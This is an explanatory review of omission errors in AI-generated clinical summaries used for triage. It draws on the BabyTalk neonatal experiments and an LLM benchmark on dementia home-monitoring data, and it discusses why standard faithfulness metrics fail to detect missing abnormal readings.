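# Omission errors in automatically generated clinical summaries for monitoring and triage

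## Monitoring summaries, triage and the kinds of error a summary can contain

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's condition that a clinician reads before the full record, or instead of it. Doctors and nurses have always written them. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text, now write many of them too, using hospital notes, recorded consultations or readings from home sensors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three such tools for US hospital charts: one that the software company Epic builds into its record system, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero.

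The demand for summaries comes from the volume of data. Keszthelyi, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings*, reviewed 128 articles on the subject. The review describes record systems that scatter information, repeat it through copying and pasting, and mix it with details irrelevant to care, and it links the overload to stress, delays and medical errors. Intensive care was the largest field, with 27 articles, and another 13 dealt with monitoring chronic disease.

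Many summaries feed into triage, which means sorting patients or alerts by urgency. The sorter may be a nurse at an emergency desk, a team monitoring dozens of homes, or a program that turns text into a priority score. If the sorter works from a summary, an event missing from it cannot raise the patient's priority. The omission can therefore lead to under-triage, which means giving a patient less urgency than the condition requires.

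### One day in a monitored home

*TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a British project that fitted sensors in the homes of 56 people with dementia. Motion and door sensors record movement around the house. A mat under the mattress logs sleep every minute, so an eight-hour night produces 480 entries. The residents measure their own blood pressure, pulse, temperature and weight with connected devices, in principle once a day, and the project adds information from family-doctor records and hospital visits.

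In the original project, fixed rules raised alerts, for example when systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood-pressure numbers) was below 80 or above 190 mmHg. A monitoring team then contacted the household to find out whether anything had happened. The project did not use a language model.

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to summarise the project's stored data. Each summary covers one patient-day, which is everything the devices recorded about one person on one date. The model receives the day's data as raw text, statistics or plots, and writes a short narrative for a clinician.

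Each step in producing a summary can hide more of the source data. If software first reduces the readings to a mean, a minimum and a maximum, their times are lost, and a maximum of 181 could reflect one minute of high readings or a whole afternoon of them. The model then selects what to mention. The clinician reads the resulting text and can, at best, open the readings separately, but a triage program that takes only the text as input has no access to them. Even people who can check the readings may do so less often over time. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI products that write up consultations, cites a workshop of the British medicines regulator where delegates described a "reliance bias", in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

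The alert rules catch only some abnormal readings. Shukla and colleagues count a systolic pressure above 140 as abnormal, but the project's alarm goes off only above 190. A reading of 180 would not trigger the alarm, so a clinician who reads only the summary will miss it if the summary leaves it out.

### Why the model has to choose

An LLM summariser takes the record and an instruction, the prompt, as one long text and continues it a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each time among the continuations its training makes likely. The choice can be partly random. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), a news report on a viewpoint article by Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan, gives this randomness as one reason why summaries of the same record vary. The other is that there is no single correct answer about which data to include and in what order. The basic procedure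 does not check that the finished text includes the important facts in the record, so a developer who wants that check has to add it.

Summaries are also short by design. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 reduced doctors' notes of about 800 words to summaries with a median of 235. In one dataset in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), hospital records averaged 358 sentences and the summaries were a tenth as long, so most sentences had to be left out regardless of what they contained.

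Some products appear to produce notes of about the same length every time. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a note, and found that a consultation of about 5 minutes and one of about 11 produced notes of similar length. A fixed length is most limiting in eventful cases, which have more to record. Across the products, though, Draper and colleagues found no significant link between a note's length and its number of errors, serious or otherwise, so longer notes are not necessarily safer.

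### Five summaries of one blood-pressure record

In an invented record, an 82-year-old woman measures her blood pressure five times in a day, and the cuff stores 132/78 at 09:10, 178/98 at 14:20, 181/101 at 14:50, 176/97 at 15:30 and 136/80 at 20:05. Shukla and colleagues use limits of 140 for the first number and 90 for the second, so all three afternoon readings are too high. They span 70 minutes, so a single faulty measurement is an unlikely explanation. These high readings are the day's critical event, meaning a finding or change in a patient's state that should alter what is done or how soon. No reading is high enough to set off the project's alarm.

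| Summary of the day | Kind | Likely response of a triage nurse |
|---|---|---|
| "Systolic pressure high from 14:20 to 15:30, peak 181 (limit 140). Morning and evening readings normal." | Correct | Calls the patient that day |
| "Readings of pressure being 132 and at the end 136, these OK, whereas high ones, 178 and 181 and 176 systolic, in the period 14:20 up to 15:30 occurred." | Stylistic fault | Reads it twice, then calls |
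| "Five blood-pressure readings today. Morning 132/78, evening 136/80." | Omission | Does nothing, or wonders about the other three |
| "Blood pressure normal all day." | False reassurance | Does nothing and has no reason to wonder |
| "Systolic pressure slightly high, peak 148, around 09:10." | Commission | Leaves it for the next routine review |

A stylistic fault is a defect of wording, order, length or tone that leaves the facts intact. It slows the reader and can sometimes do harm. Goodman, Yi and Morgan argue that length, organisation and tone can all influence a clinician's interpretation. But the nurse who struggles through the second summary can still see the 181.

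An omission is clinically important information that is in the source but missing from the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) says that an omission "leaves no text to point at". Every word of the third summary is true, so a reviewer who checked it line by line against the cuff's memory would find nothing wrong.

Commission covers whatever the summary adds or alters. The fifth summary alters both the size and the time of the rise, so a doctor looking for a cause would ask about breakfast instead of the early afternoon. These systems seem prone to errors about time. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of phone calls about heart-attack patients, 2 of 31 summaries put events in the wrong order, and on several occasions a summary listed a drug as given when the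 doctor had only considered or prepared it.

A hallucination is an error of commission with no support in the source. Draper and colleagues give the example of a note that records "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. They classify a note that says symptoms had lasted a week, when the patient said a year, as a factual inaccuracy. The viewpoint article gives a subtler example, in which a radiography report mentioned chills and a cough and the summary added "fever". The added word completes a familiar set of symptoms and could change the diagnosis.

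False reassurance, a statement that all is normal when the source shows an abnormality, is hard to classify because it both omits the abnormality and asserts something untrue. Researchers classify it differently. Shukla and colleagues, who found a real example in their dementia data, call it both omission and misclassification. Williams and colleagues count a scan wrongly reported as normal as an inaccuracy. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a study of automated history-taking, treats turning a positive finding into a negative one as a "polarity error", separate from omission. A low omission rate may therefore exclude false reassurance, so readers comparing rates between papers need to check how each one classified it.

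### Salience and coverage

Leaving information out of a summary is an omission only if the information is important. The correct summary in the table leaves out the exact morning and evening values, but this is not an omission because readers don't need them. Identifying an omission therefore requires judging both salience, which is how strongly a piece of source information deserves a place in the summary, and coverage, which is whether it appears there in any wording. Lin and colleagues and Bedi and colleagues both define omission this way, counting a source sentence as omitted only if it is salient and the summary does not cover it.

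Most of a patient's record is not salient enough to include in a summary. Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the account of each stay written by a clinician who knew the patient. The model classified 63.5% of the sentences as unrelated to anything in the clinician's account. Only 5.9% appeared there directly, and the rest had a looser connection, such as a date or a value behind a statement. Summaries have to leave things out, and in the study of heart-attack calls, the raters who noted that useful test results were missing also often praised the summaries for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) conclude that the best omission rate depends on the context, the quality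 of the input and who will read the result. They call an omission "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, which is close to the idea of a critical event.

Judging whether a summary covers a fact is easier, but some cases are unclear, such as when the patient reported severe pain and the summary mentions only "pain". *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring omissions, counts the missing "severe" as an omission. A more lenient rule would give a lower count for the same summary.

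Salience is harder to assess. Fox and colleagues asked two advanced language models to grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.177, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given written grading rules and a larger set of details, reached 0.662. Some of that improvement may come from the change of models and material, but the first figure alone is a reason not to ask a model, without further guidance, whether a summary contains "everything important".

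Omissions are hard to weigh partly because a fact's importance depends on which diagnosis the doctor is considering. In an example from Schumacher and colleagues, a language model summarised a conversation between a doctor and Stephanie, a 49-year-old with fatigue and dizziness. The summary left out her low level of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood. Their method gives this omission the full weight of 1, since low haemoglobin could well explain the fatigue. The summary also left out her trip to Vermont to explore the mountains, which would normally matter little and gets a weight of 0.1. But if the doctor suspects Lyme disease, an infection that people catch from tick bites, the trip may be critical and the summary lacks a main clue. They make the same point about a fondness for iceberg lettuce, which is trivial unless someone suspects *Listeria*, a bacterium that spreads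 through food.

The summariser has to keep or omit the mention of Vermont before the doctor has thought of Lyme disease, and the doctor may not think of Lyme disease if that mention is missing. Schumacher and colleagues address this by giving extra weight to any fact that by itself supports a possible diagnosis, even an unlikely one.

Readers also come back to a record with new questions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* lists several times when doctors return to a chart, including before admission, when choosing a treatment and before ward rounds. In a monitored home, repeated trips to the bathroom at night are irrelevant to someone reviewing blood pressure, but they could be the most useful information of the day for someone looking for a urinary infection. Palermo and colleagues list urinary infections among the preventable causes of hospital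 admission for people with dementia. A summary for triage has a narrower task, because its reader mainly wants to know who needs attention first.

### Counting what is missing

Counting is simple once someone has fixed a list of critical events. Suppose a month of monitoring contains 10 such events, and the summaries report 8 events, of which 6 happened and 2 did not. Event recall is the share of the critical events in the source that the summaries report, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the reported events that are real, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Omissions lower recall, and invented events lower precision. Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a summary that copied the entire record would score 100%.

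Recall also depends on what counts as reporting an event. Shukla and colleagues count an event as reported if the summary names the vital sign and explicitly marks it as abnormal, as in "high blood pressure". By that rule, the fifth summary in the table still gets full recall for the day, even though it gives the wrong peak at the wrong hour.

The same arithmetic applies to a checker, meaning a person or program that looks for faulty summaries. A checker's sensitivity, the usual medical word for recall, is the share of faulty summaries that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that it flags. If a checker flags 15 of 20 faulty summaries and 8 of 80 sound ones, its sensitivity is 75%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and 15 of its 23 flags are correct.

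If the summariser improves until only 4 summaries in 100 are faulty and the checker stays the same, the checker will flag 3 of the 4 faulty summaries and about 10 of the 96 sound ones. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unchanged, but about 10 of its 13 flags are now false, and a busy clinician may soon stop opening them.

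## Neonatal intensive care: testing generated text by the decisions it leads to

Recall and precision describe a summary's text, but in the 2000s, researchers in Aberdeen and Edinburgh measured what doctors and nurses chose to do after reading a summary. Their project, BabyTalk, developed programs that wrote summaries for a neonatal intensive care unit, a ward for premature and seriously ill newborns. The programs, which predate large language models, used hand-written rules and a store of medical concepts.

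The project began as a response to problems with how wards displayed sensor data. Hunter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) report in *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows* that one patient's sensors produce almost a million readings a day, which bedside computers show as line graphs. An earlier study had found that junior staff, who give most of the immediate care, spent only about 5% of their time looking at these displays. The graphs also contain many artefacts, which are false readings that appear when a probe slips or falls off.

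*A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 40 staff chose more of the appropriate actions after reading descriptions written by experts than after viewing graphs of the data. However, *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) notes that some of those descriptions had taken several hours to write, so no ward could produce them routinely. The BabyTalk project aimed to generate them by computer.

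### How BT-45 turned readings into sentences

The project's first system, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data. Seven sensor channels recorded heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, oxygen and carbon dioxide measured through the skin, and temperature at the chest and toe. At one reading a second per channel, that makes about 18,900 readings per summary. The program also received events staff logged, such as drugs, procedures and changes to equipment settings. It worked in four stages, and information could disappear at each one.

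The first stage, signal analysis, searched the sensor data for trends, spikes and artefacts. Later stages could not report a pattern it missed. Reiter and colleagues found signal analysis weak at detecting patterns lasting minutes rather than seconds, and at identifying a long trend with short spikes on top of it.

The data interpretation stage then combined these findings with the logged events and inferred links such as cause and effect. In one record, staff tried to insert a line into a vein at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and removed it each time. BT-45 merged the six log entries into a single failed procedure starting at 13:53, which shortened the text but lost the times of the later attempts.

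The document planner chose what to mention by giving each event an importance score. Experts had fixed some scores in advance, so that a surgical operation always appeared. The program calculated others, for instance from how long a pattern lasted. The planner left out events with low scores.

The last stage, which the researchers call microplanning and realisation, produced the sentences, and the main risk here was to the order and timing of events. Two summaries of the same emergency, printed by Hunter and colleagues, show this. The experts described it almost minute by minute: staff suctioned the airway at about 16:45, oxygen saturation was down to 20% and heart rate to 60 at 17:00, the breathing tube was out at 17:02, and a new one was in by 17:08. BT-45 put the falls in oxygen, the slow heartbeats, the new tube and the resuscitation into one paragraph about "the next 24 minutes", without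 giving a time for any of them. A reader could not tell whether the heart had slowed before or after staff replaced the tube.

BT-45 also left out the suction and the fact that the baby was pale and unresponsive. But it included blood test results and bruised skin, which the experts had not mentioned.

### The experiment in Edinburgh

*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) tested BT-45 with 18 doctors and 17 nurses from the neonatal unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. The study used 24 scenarios taken from the records of real babies. In 21, ward staff had gone on to take one of seven actions, such as supporting blood pressure or checking the monitoring equipment. In the other three, the data called for no action.

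Each participant saw eight scenarios as graphs, eight as expert text and eight as BT-45 text, in three sessions away from the ward. The researchers rotated the scenarios between formats, so nobody saw the same one twice. A consultant and two experienced nurses had written the expert texts, which described the data without interpreting it. Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the texts. For each scenario, they had three minutes to choose any number of actions from a list of 18 that included "no action".

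The three clinicians who wrote the expert texts had also classed each scenario's 18 actions as appropriate, inappropriate (possibly harmful) or neutral. A participant's score was the share of the appropriate actions they chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones, so a perfect score was 1. In a scenario with 2 appropriate and 13 inappropriate actions, a nurse who chose one appropriate and two inappropriate actions would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35.

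| Format | Average score, all staff | Average score, junior nurses | Seconds to first appropriate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 | 0.31 | 73 |
| Expert text | 0.39 | 0.43 | 77 |
| BT-45 text | 0.34 | 0.28 | 79 |

Expert text led to better decisions than graphs, as in the earlier experiment, while BT-45 text only matched the graphs. The advantage of expert text was small. It beat each of the other two formats in direct comparisons, but a test across all three just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Junior nurses seemed to gain most from expert text, but the differences between staff groups could be due to chance, as could the differences in speed. When van der Meulen and colleagues scored only the share of chosen actions that were appropriate, they found no significant difference between the formats.

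BT-45 tied with the graphs, but with 35 participants whose scores varied widely, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Still, the staff used similar graphs every day and had never worked with BT-45's text, so a tie was a respectable result for a prototype.

Two features of the design affect the comparison. The people who wrote the expert texts also wrote the answer key, and their view of the right action may have influenced which facts they included, even though a computer scientist checked the texts for clinical interpretation. The experts' selection of events also helped participants who saw graphs, because the event markers beneath the graphs showed only events that the expert texts mentioned. These participants did not have to sort through the full log.

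### Missing content, weak narrative and misleading times

Reiter and colleagues then looked for scenarios where BT-45 had done badly. They grouped the scores by the main action each scenario called for, with three scenarios per action.

| Main action needed | Expert text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Check or adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
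| Adjust breathing support by continuous air pressure | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 did about as well as the experts, or slightly better, on five of the eight actions. Nearly all of its shortfall came from the other three.

The gap was largest in the equipment scenarios, where missing content was the cause. Sensors were producing false readings, and somebody needed to check the sensors. BT-45 correctly identified such readings as artefacts, gave them low importance and left most of them out. Omitting artefacts makes sense when the baby needs treatment, because a list of loose probes would distract the reader, but here the artefacts were the critical event. Reiter and colleagues considered having the program first work out whether staff should attend to the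 baby or to the sensors, but were unsure whether this was feasible or even desirable.

The same rule produced a passage that baffled participants. BT-45 reported that the oxygen reading from the skin had decreased to 8.1, and soon afterwards that it had decreased to 9.3. The reading had jumped to about 19 in between, but the program left this out as an artefact. Readers could detect the omission because a reading cannot decrease from 8.1 to 9.3.

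In the temperature scenarios, BT-45 mostly reported the facts, but its narrative was weak. For one baby, it gave a chest temperature of 36.4 and a toe temperature of 34.0, then added in a new paragraph that the toe had cooled to 33.4. The experts wrote "He is warm centrally but T2 [the toe sensor] drifts down". The information is nearly the same, but only the experts' sentence contrasts the warm body with the cooling toe. Across all 24 scenarios, BT-45 wrote 18 paragraphs that mentioned one of the two temperatures without the other, and the experts wrote 3. BT-45 may also have omitted some content, because temperature changes slowly and the signal analysis was poor at slow patterns.

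In scenarios where no action was needed, BT-45 listed starting values and small changes but did not give an overview of how each measurement had behaved over the whole period. This is the least reliable of the three findings. *Textual Properties and Task Based Evaluation* (Gatt and Portet, 2010) later excluded these scenarios because the list of choices included harmless or even appropriate actions alongside "no action", which may have misled some participants.

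Poor reporting of time could amount to a factual error, in effect an error of commission. If the third attempt to insert the line had succeeded, BT-45 would have reported that the line went in at 13:53 after three attempts. But 13:53 was when the procedure started, and the successful attempt would have been at 14:08. The sentence is fluent and mentions every attempt, yet a reader would conclude that the baby had had a working line for 15 minutes longer than was true.

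These cases make omissions harder to distinguish from stylistic faults. A summary can mention every event without conveying that one led to another, or that two readings are moving apart. If that relationship should change the treatment, failing to convey it is an omission, even though checking the events one by one would not reveal it.

The evidence that weak narrative impaired decisions is only suggestive. Reiter and colleagues based their explanations on studying the texts after seeing the scores, and did not test versions of BT-45's summaries rewritten as better narratives. However, two specialists in language analysis independently judged that the expert texts did much more to link related events into a whole. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, which describes the complete system, also lists narrative and the reporting of time among BT-45's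 weaknesses.

The number of events mentioned does not explain the results either. Gatt and Portet (2009), in *Text content and task performance*, found that the expert texts mentioned about 20 events on average and BT-45's about 17, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of texts often mentioned different events, though. Reiter and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.21, where 1 means an identical selection. Decisions tended to be worse with BT-45 texts that mentioned more events (a correlation of −0.47), perhaps because eventful cases are harder.

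The expert texts contained more events relevant to the appropriate actions, but within each set of texts, this relevance was almost unrelated to the scores. The 2010 analysis used a more refined measure of relevance, which accounted for the baby's condition and the seriousness of each event. Gatt and Portet report that measures based on medical knowledge were related to some aspects of decision-making, unlike measures of how many words a text shared with the expert version.

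### BT-Nurse on the ward

BabyTalk's next test took place on the ward. BT-Nurse drafted summaries for the handover between 12-hour nursing shifts, using only the electronic patient record. It covered breathing and circulation but not the rest of the baby's care. For two months, outgoing and incoming nurses at the Edinburgh unit assessed its summaries under supervision. They found 90% understandable, 70% accurate and 59% helpful.

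The difference between the first and last figures means that at least about three in ten summaries were clear to the nurses but did not help them. Nurses also asked for content that the summaries lacked. An outgoing nurse is well placed to notice such omissions after a whole shift with the baby, while an incoming nurse may have little to compare the summary with. The researchers concluded that automatic shift summaries were technically possible, but that making a system ready for routine use would take considerable further engineering. One difficulty was that the hospital had designed its electronic data mainly for staff to view on screen.

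### Decisions compared with ratings

A rating depends on what the rater notices. During the BT-45 experiment, participants repeatedly complained about the layout and about changes that did not follow from one another. Missing warnings about faulty sensors were not among the repeated complaints, although BT-45's readers fell furthest behind in the equipment scenarios. Their choices revealed an omission they could not see in the text. A test based on decisions can detect such omissions because the answer key comes from people who have seen the full data.

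The method takes up clinicians' time, and the Edinburgh experiment took 35 of them away from their work three times each. A score also does not show which sentence misled a participant. The participants could not examine the baby, whereas on the ward a glance might make up for a poor summary.

The scoring also did not weight actions by importance. One equipment scenario had four appropriate actions: adjusting the monitoring equipment, comforting the baby, managing temperature and analysing a blood sample. A nurse who chose the last three and overlooked the equipment would score 0.75, far above the average, despite missing the main problem. An unnecessary blood transfusion, one of 12 inappropriate actions, would lower the score by only 0.08. A test meant to detect omitted critical events would need to give more weight to the actions those events call for.

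No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment using summaries written by language models. Williams and colleagues (emergency notes) and Shukla and colleagues (home sensor data) looked for errors in the text instead. A repeat would be useful because language models write far more fluently than BT-45 did, which could fix the disjointed narrative without improving the choice of events. Fluency might also make some omissions harder to find. Participants noticed the missing jump in oxygen only because BT-45 had written, clumsily, that a reading of 8.1 "decreased" to 9.3.

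## Home monitoring in dementia: fluent summaries that leave out abnormal readings

Language models usually write more fluently than BT-45 did. In the dementia study by Shukla and colleagues, daily summaries written by the small model Llama-3-8B scored 4 out of 5 for clarity but reported none of the abnormal readings in the patients' data.

Shukla and colleagues could count the missing readings because they used fixed rules to list the events in each day's data, then checked whether the summary mentioned each one. They call this event-based evaluation. The data cover 2,803 patient-days, and they held back 100 for the test and kept the rest for developing their prompts.

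### From a day of readings to a score

A program compares each vital sign with a fixed range, so no doctor has to label the days. The ranges are 50 to 90 beats per minute for heart rate, 90 to 140 mmHg for systolic pressure, 60 to 90 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the lower of the two blood-pressure numbers) and 35.0 to 37.5 °C for temperature. The program records an abnormality event when a value falls outside its range, and adds a duration event if the values stay outside the range for 30 minutes or more.

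The scoring program then searches the summary for each event. It counts an event as mentioned only if the summary explicitly indicates that it is abnormal, so "systolic pressure 177" alone does not count.

Besides event recall, the researchers calculate a second score from the summary:

Measurement coverage = kinds of measurement that the devices recorded and the summary mentions ÷ kinds of measurement that the devices recorded

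In an invented example, devices record a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, movement and sleep for a day. Systolic pressure is 166 at 10:05, 171 at 10:25 and 168 at 10:45. Temperature reaches 38.2 °C and heart rate reaches 96. The list therefore contains three abnormality events (pressure, temperature and heart rate) and one duration event, the 40 minutes of high pressure. The summary reads: "Systolic blood pressure was high. Heart rate and temperature were recorded. The patient slept for seven hours."

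The summary mentions one of the three abnormalities (33%) and does not mention the duration event (0%), so its event recall is 1 in 4, or 25%. Its measurement coverage is 4 out of 5, or 80%, because only movement is missing. Omitting the fever and the fast pulse, which together might point to an infection, does not lower its measurement coverage, because the summary names both measurements without giving their values.

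High measurement coverage is weak evidence that a summary is complete. In the results, one model's summaries mentioned 99% of the kinds of data available but 19% of the abnormalities, while another's mentioned 16% of the kinds of data and 37% of the abnormalities.

### Results for raw data, statistics and plots

The three input formats left the models different amounts of work. With raw data, the model had to do all the arithmetic. With statistics, software had already computed the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each measurement and marked abnormal values. With plots, the limits were marked on the images, and a model that can read images described the plots.

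Four small models with downloadable weights received the two text versions. Their names include their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's commercial model, received the charts.

| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | Measurement coverage | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
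| Raw data | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw data | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw data | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
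| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

Shukla and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores on raw data to the difficulty of aggregating long sequences of numbers. That is plausible, and giving the models statistics does help. But the statistics also marked abnormal values, so the models only had to report them, and the best of the four still left out nearly two thirds. Some of the omissions must therefore come from how the models select what to include, not from poor arithmetic.

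Even in the best result in the table, the summaries leave out more than half of the abnormalities. This matters most where a triage program takes only the summary text as input.

### Why the text scores barely react to silence

The last three columns of the table show the kind of scores developers commonly use to judge summaries, but none of these scores is designed to detect missing information.

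*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) measures whether the source supports the summary. It uses a model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method splits both texts into sentences, and the model scores every pair of source and summary sentences between 0 and 1. In the simpler of the method's two versions, each summary sentence keeps its highest score, and the average of these is the summary's score.

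In their worked example, a summary has three sentences with best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the third sentence raises the average to 0.985. This improves the summary, because the source doesn't support that sentence. But deleting a true and important sentence can raise the average in the same way. Suppose three harmless sentences about a patient's day score 0.9 each, and "systolic pressure was abnormally high" scores 0.5 because the table of readings contains numbers rather than those words. Deleting the warning raises the average from 0.8 to 0.9.

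AlignScore has a similar structure. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. Both methods check whether the source supports each summary sentence, but not whether each fact in the source appears in the summary.

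A summary that falsely reports normal blood pressure should score lower on these measures than one that omits the reading, because it contradicts the data. But the scoring model can detect the contradiction only if it classifies 177 as too high, and a table of readings may not mark it as abnormal. The score is also averaged across sentences, so one false sentence in a summary of ten can lower it by 0.1 at most.

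For the clarity score, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated coherence, readability and professional tone. A summary can have all three and still omit every abnormal reading. When Llama-3-8B received statistics instead of raw data, its abnormality recall rose from 0 to 33.3%. The other three scores would not have revealed this change: clarity stayed at 4.00, SummaC rose from 0.57 to 0.64, and AlignScore fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

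Shukla and colleagues describe a "fluency illusion", in which polished text hides omissions. The Llama models fit that description better than the Gemma models, whose summaries of raw data were incomplete and also scored below 2 for clarity. SummaC and AlignScore results seem unrelated to omissions. The plot summaries scored low on both, but this doesn't show that better event recall lowers such scores, since average SummaC across the four text models rose from about 0.50 to 0.57 with the switch to statistics. The plot summaries may have scored low because their prompt required stock sentences such as "No labeled events visible", which a table of readings hardly supports.

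Some automatic measures are sensitive to missing content. Laban and colleagues mention methods that generate questions from the source and check whether the summary gives the same answers. The dementia study did not include one, so its comparison covers only measures that were unlikely to catch omissions. A question-based measure would also have trouble with sensor data, because a night in bed produces hundreds of readings and most questions would be about unimportant ones.

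### Two blood-pressure records

On 20 April 2019, one participant had a systolic pressure of 177 mmHg. The summary included a fluent, on-topic but falsely reassuring sentence: "Blood pressure remained within normal limits."

In the second case, on 11 June 2019, another participant's systolic pressure was 188 at 14:36 and 183 at 17:18. Someone may then have been rechecking it, because five more readings followed between 17:41 and 17:55, ranging from 173 to 181. The summary reported a peak of 150, sustained from 13:00 to 13:30.

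Like the invented summary that gave the wrong peak at the wrong hour, this real one satisfies the mention rule. Shukla and colleagues use it to argue that an evaluation should also check values and times. Their recall formula checks neither, so the summaries may have described a smaller share of abnormalities correctly than the table suggests.

Neither patient's peak was high enough to set off the monitoring service's own alarm.

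### Differences between the prompts

The three inputs came with three different instructions, and these make the comparison hard to interpret.

The prompt for raw data included no normal ranges. It asked for trends and "significant spikes/dips", required a data point to support every statement, and ruled out inferring trends from single data points. A model following these instructions could reasonably write "systolic pressure 177" without comment. The scorer would count a miss, although a nurse reading the summary would see the 177. The figures of 0 to 2.1% therefore don't distinguish readings that the summary left out from readings that it gave without calling them abnormal. Shukla and colleagues don't report how many of each there were.

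The prompt for statistics supplied the ranges and required the model to use the words "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". The stricter prompt for plots showed the model one vital sign at a time and required one of three sentences, stating that the sign was abnormally high, abnormally low, or within normal range. The two sentences for abnormal signs had to include the value, and they are exactly what the scorer looks for. Measurement coverage of 100% is almost automatic because the model had to make a statement about every chart.

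This help makes Gemini's misses look worse, because its vocabulary can't explain them. If it followed the template, it probably gave false reassurance each time it missed an abnormality by writing that the vital sign was within normal range. One possible reason for the misses is that participants usually took their blood pressure once a day, so many of the charts would have contained a single dot near a line.

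A bigger problem is that the model changed along with the format. No small model received a chart, and Gemini never received the text. Later studies that varied one thing at a time suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 people with wearable devices. Given the same text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50.6% correctly and Gemma-3-27B 26.2%, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

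The evidence for charts is mixed. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), four models answered questions about the same heart-rhythm recordings, shown either as plots or as numbers. All four did slightly better with plots, and Gemma-3-27B gained most, from 42.1% to 49.7%. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell from 51.2% with text to 36.6% with a separate plot for each signal. One possible reason, from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), is that models describing a series rely mostly on accompanying text and printed numbers, and largely ignore the shape of the line. When the values were printed on the chart, the models reported the minimum, maximum and mean more accurately.

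Shukla and colleagues conclude that visual grounding helps detect events better than text does. Their data can't support that, because a stronger model, limits drawn on the charts and separate questions for each vital sign could together explain the whole advantage. Giving Gemini the statistics prompt would have largely settled the question.

### Few events and fixed limits

The duration scores are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 100%, all multiples of 20, which would be consistent with a test set containing only five duration events. Shukla and colleagues don't state the number, but it is probably very small, because a single daily reading can't show that anything lasted 30 minutes. The sleep mat recorded heart rate every minute, but Palermo and colleagues have sleep data for only 17 participants. Across the whole dataset, *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia*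 (2025) reports that sleep data are missing on 70% of days and physiological readings on 23%.

If there were five events, "100% duration recall" means the system caught all five. A system that catches only 70% of such events would still catch all five about one time in six.

A similar guess puts the number of abnormalities in the 100 days at about 48, because four of the six abnormality scores above zero (2.1, 18.8, 27.1 and 33.3%) are multiples of 1/48. If so, the plots' lead over the best statistics result (45.7% against 36.7%) is about four events, which could easily be due to chance. The increase from nearly zero to between a fifth and a third is too large to dismiss as chance.

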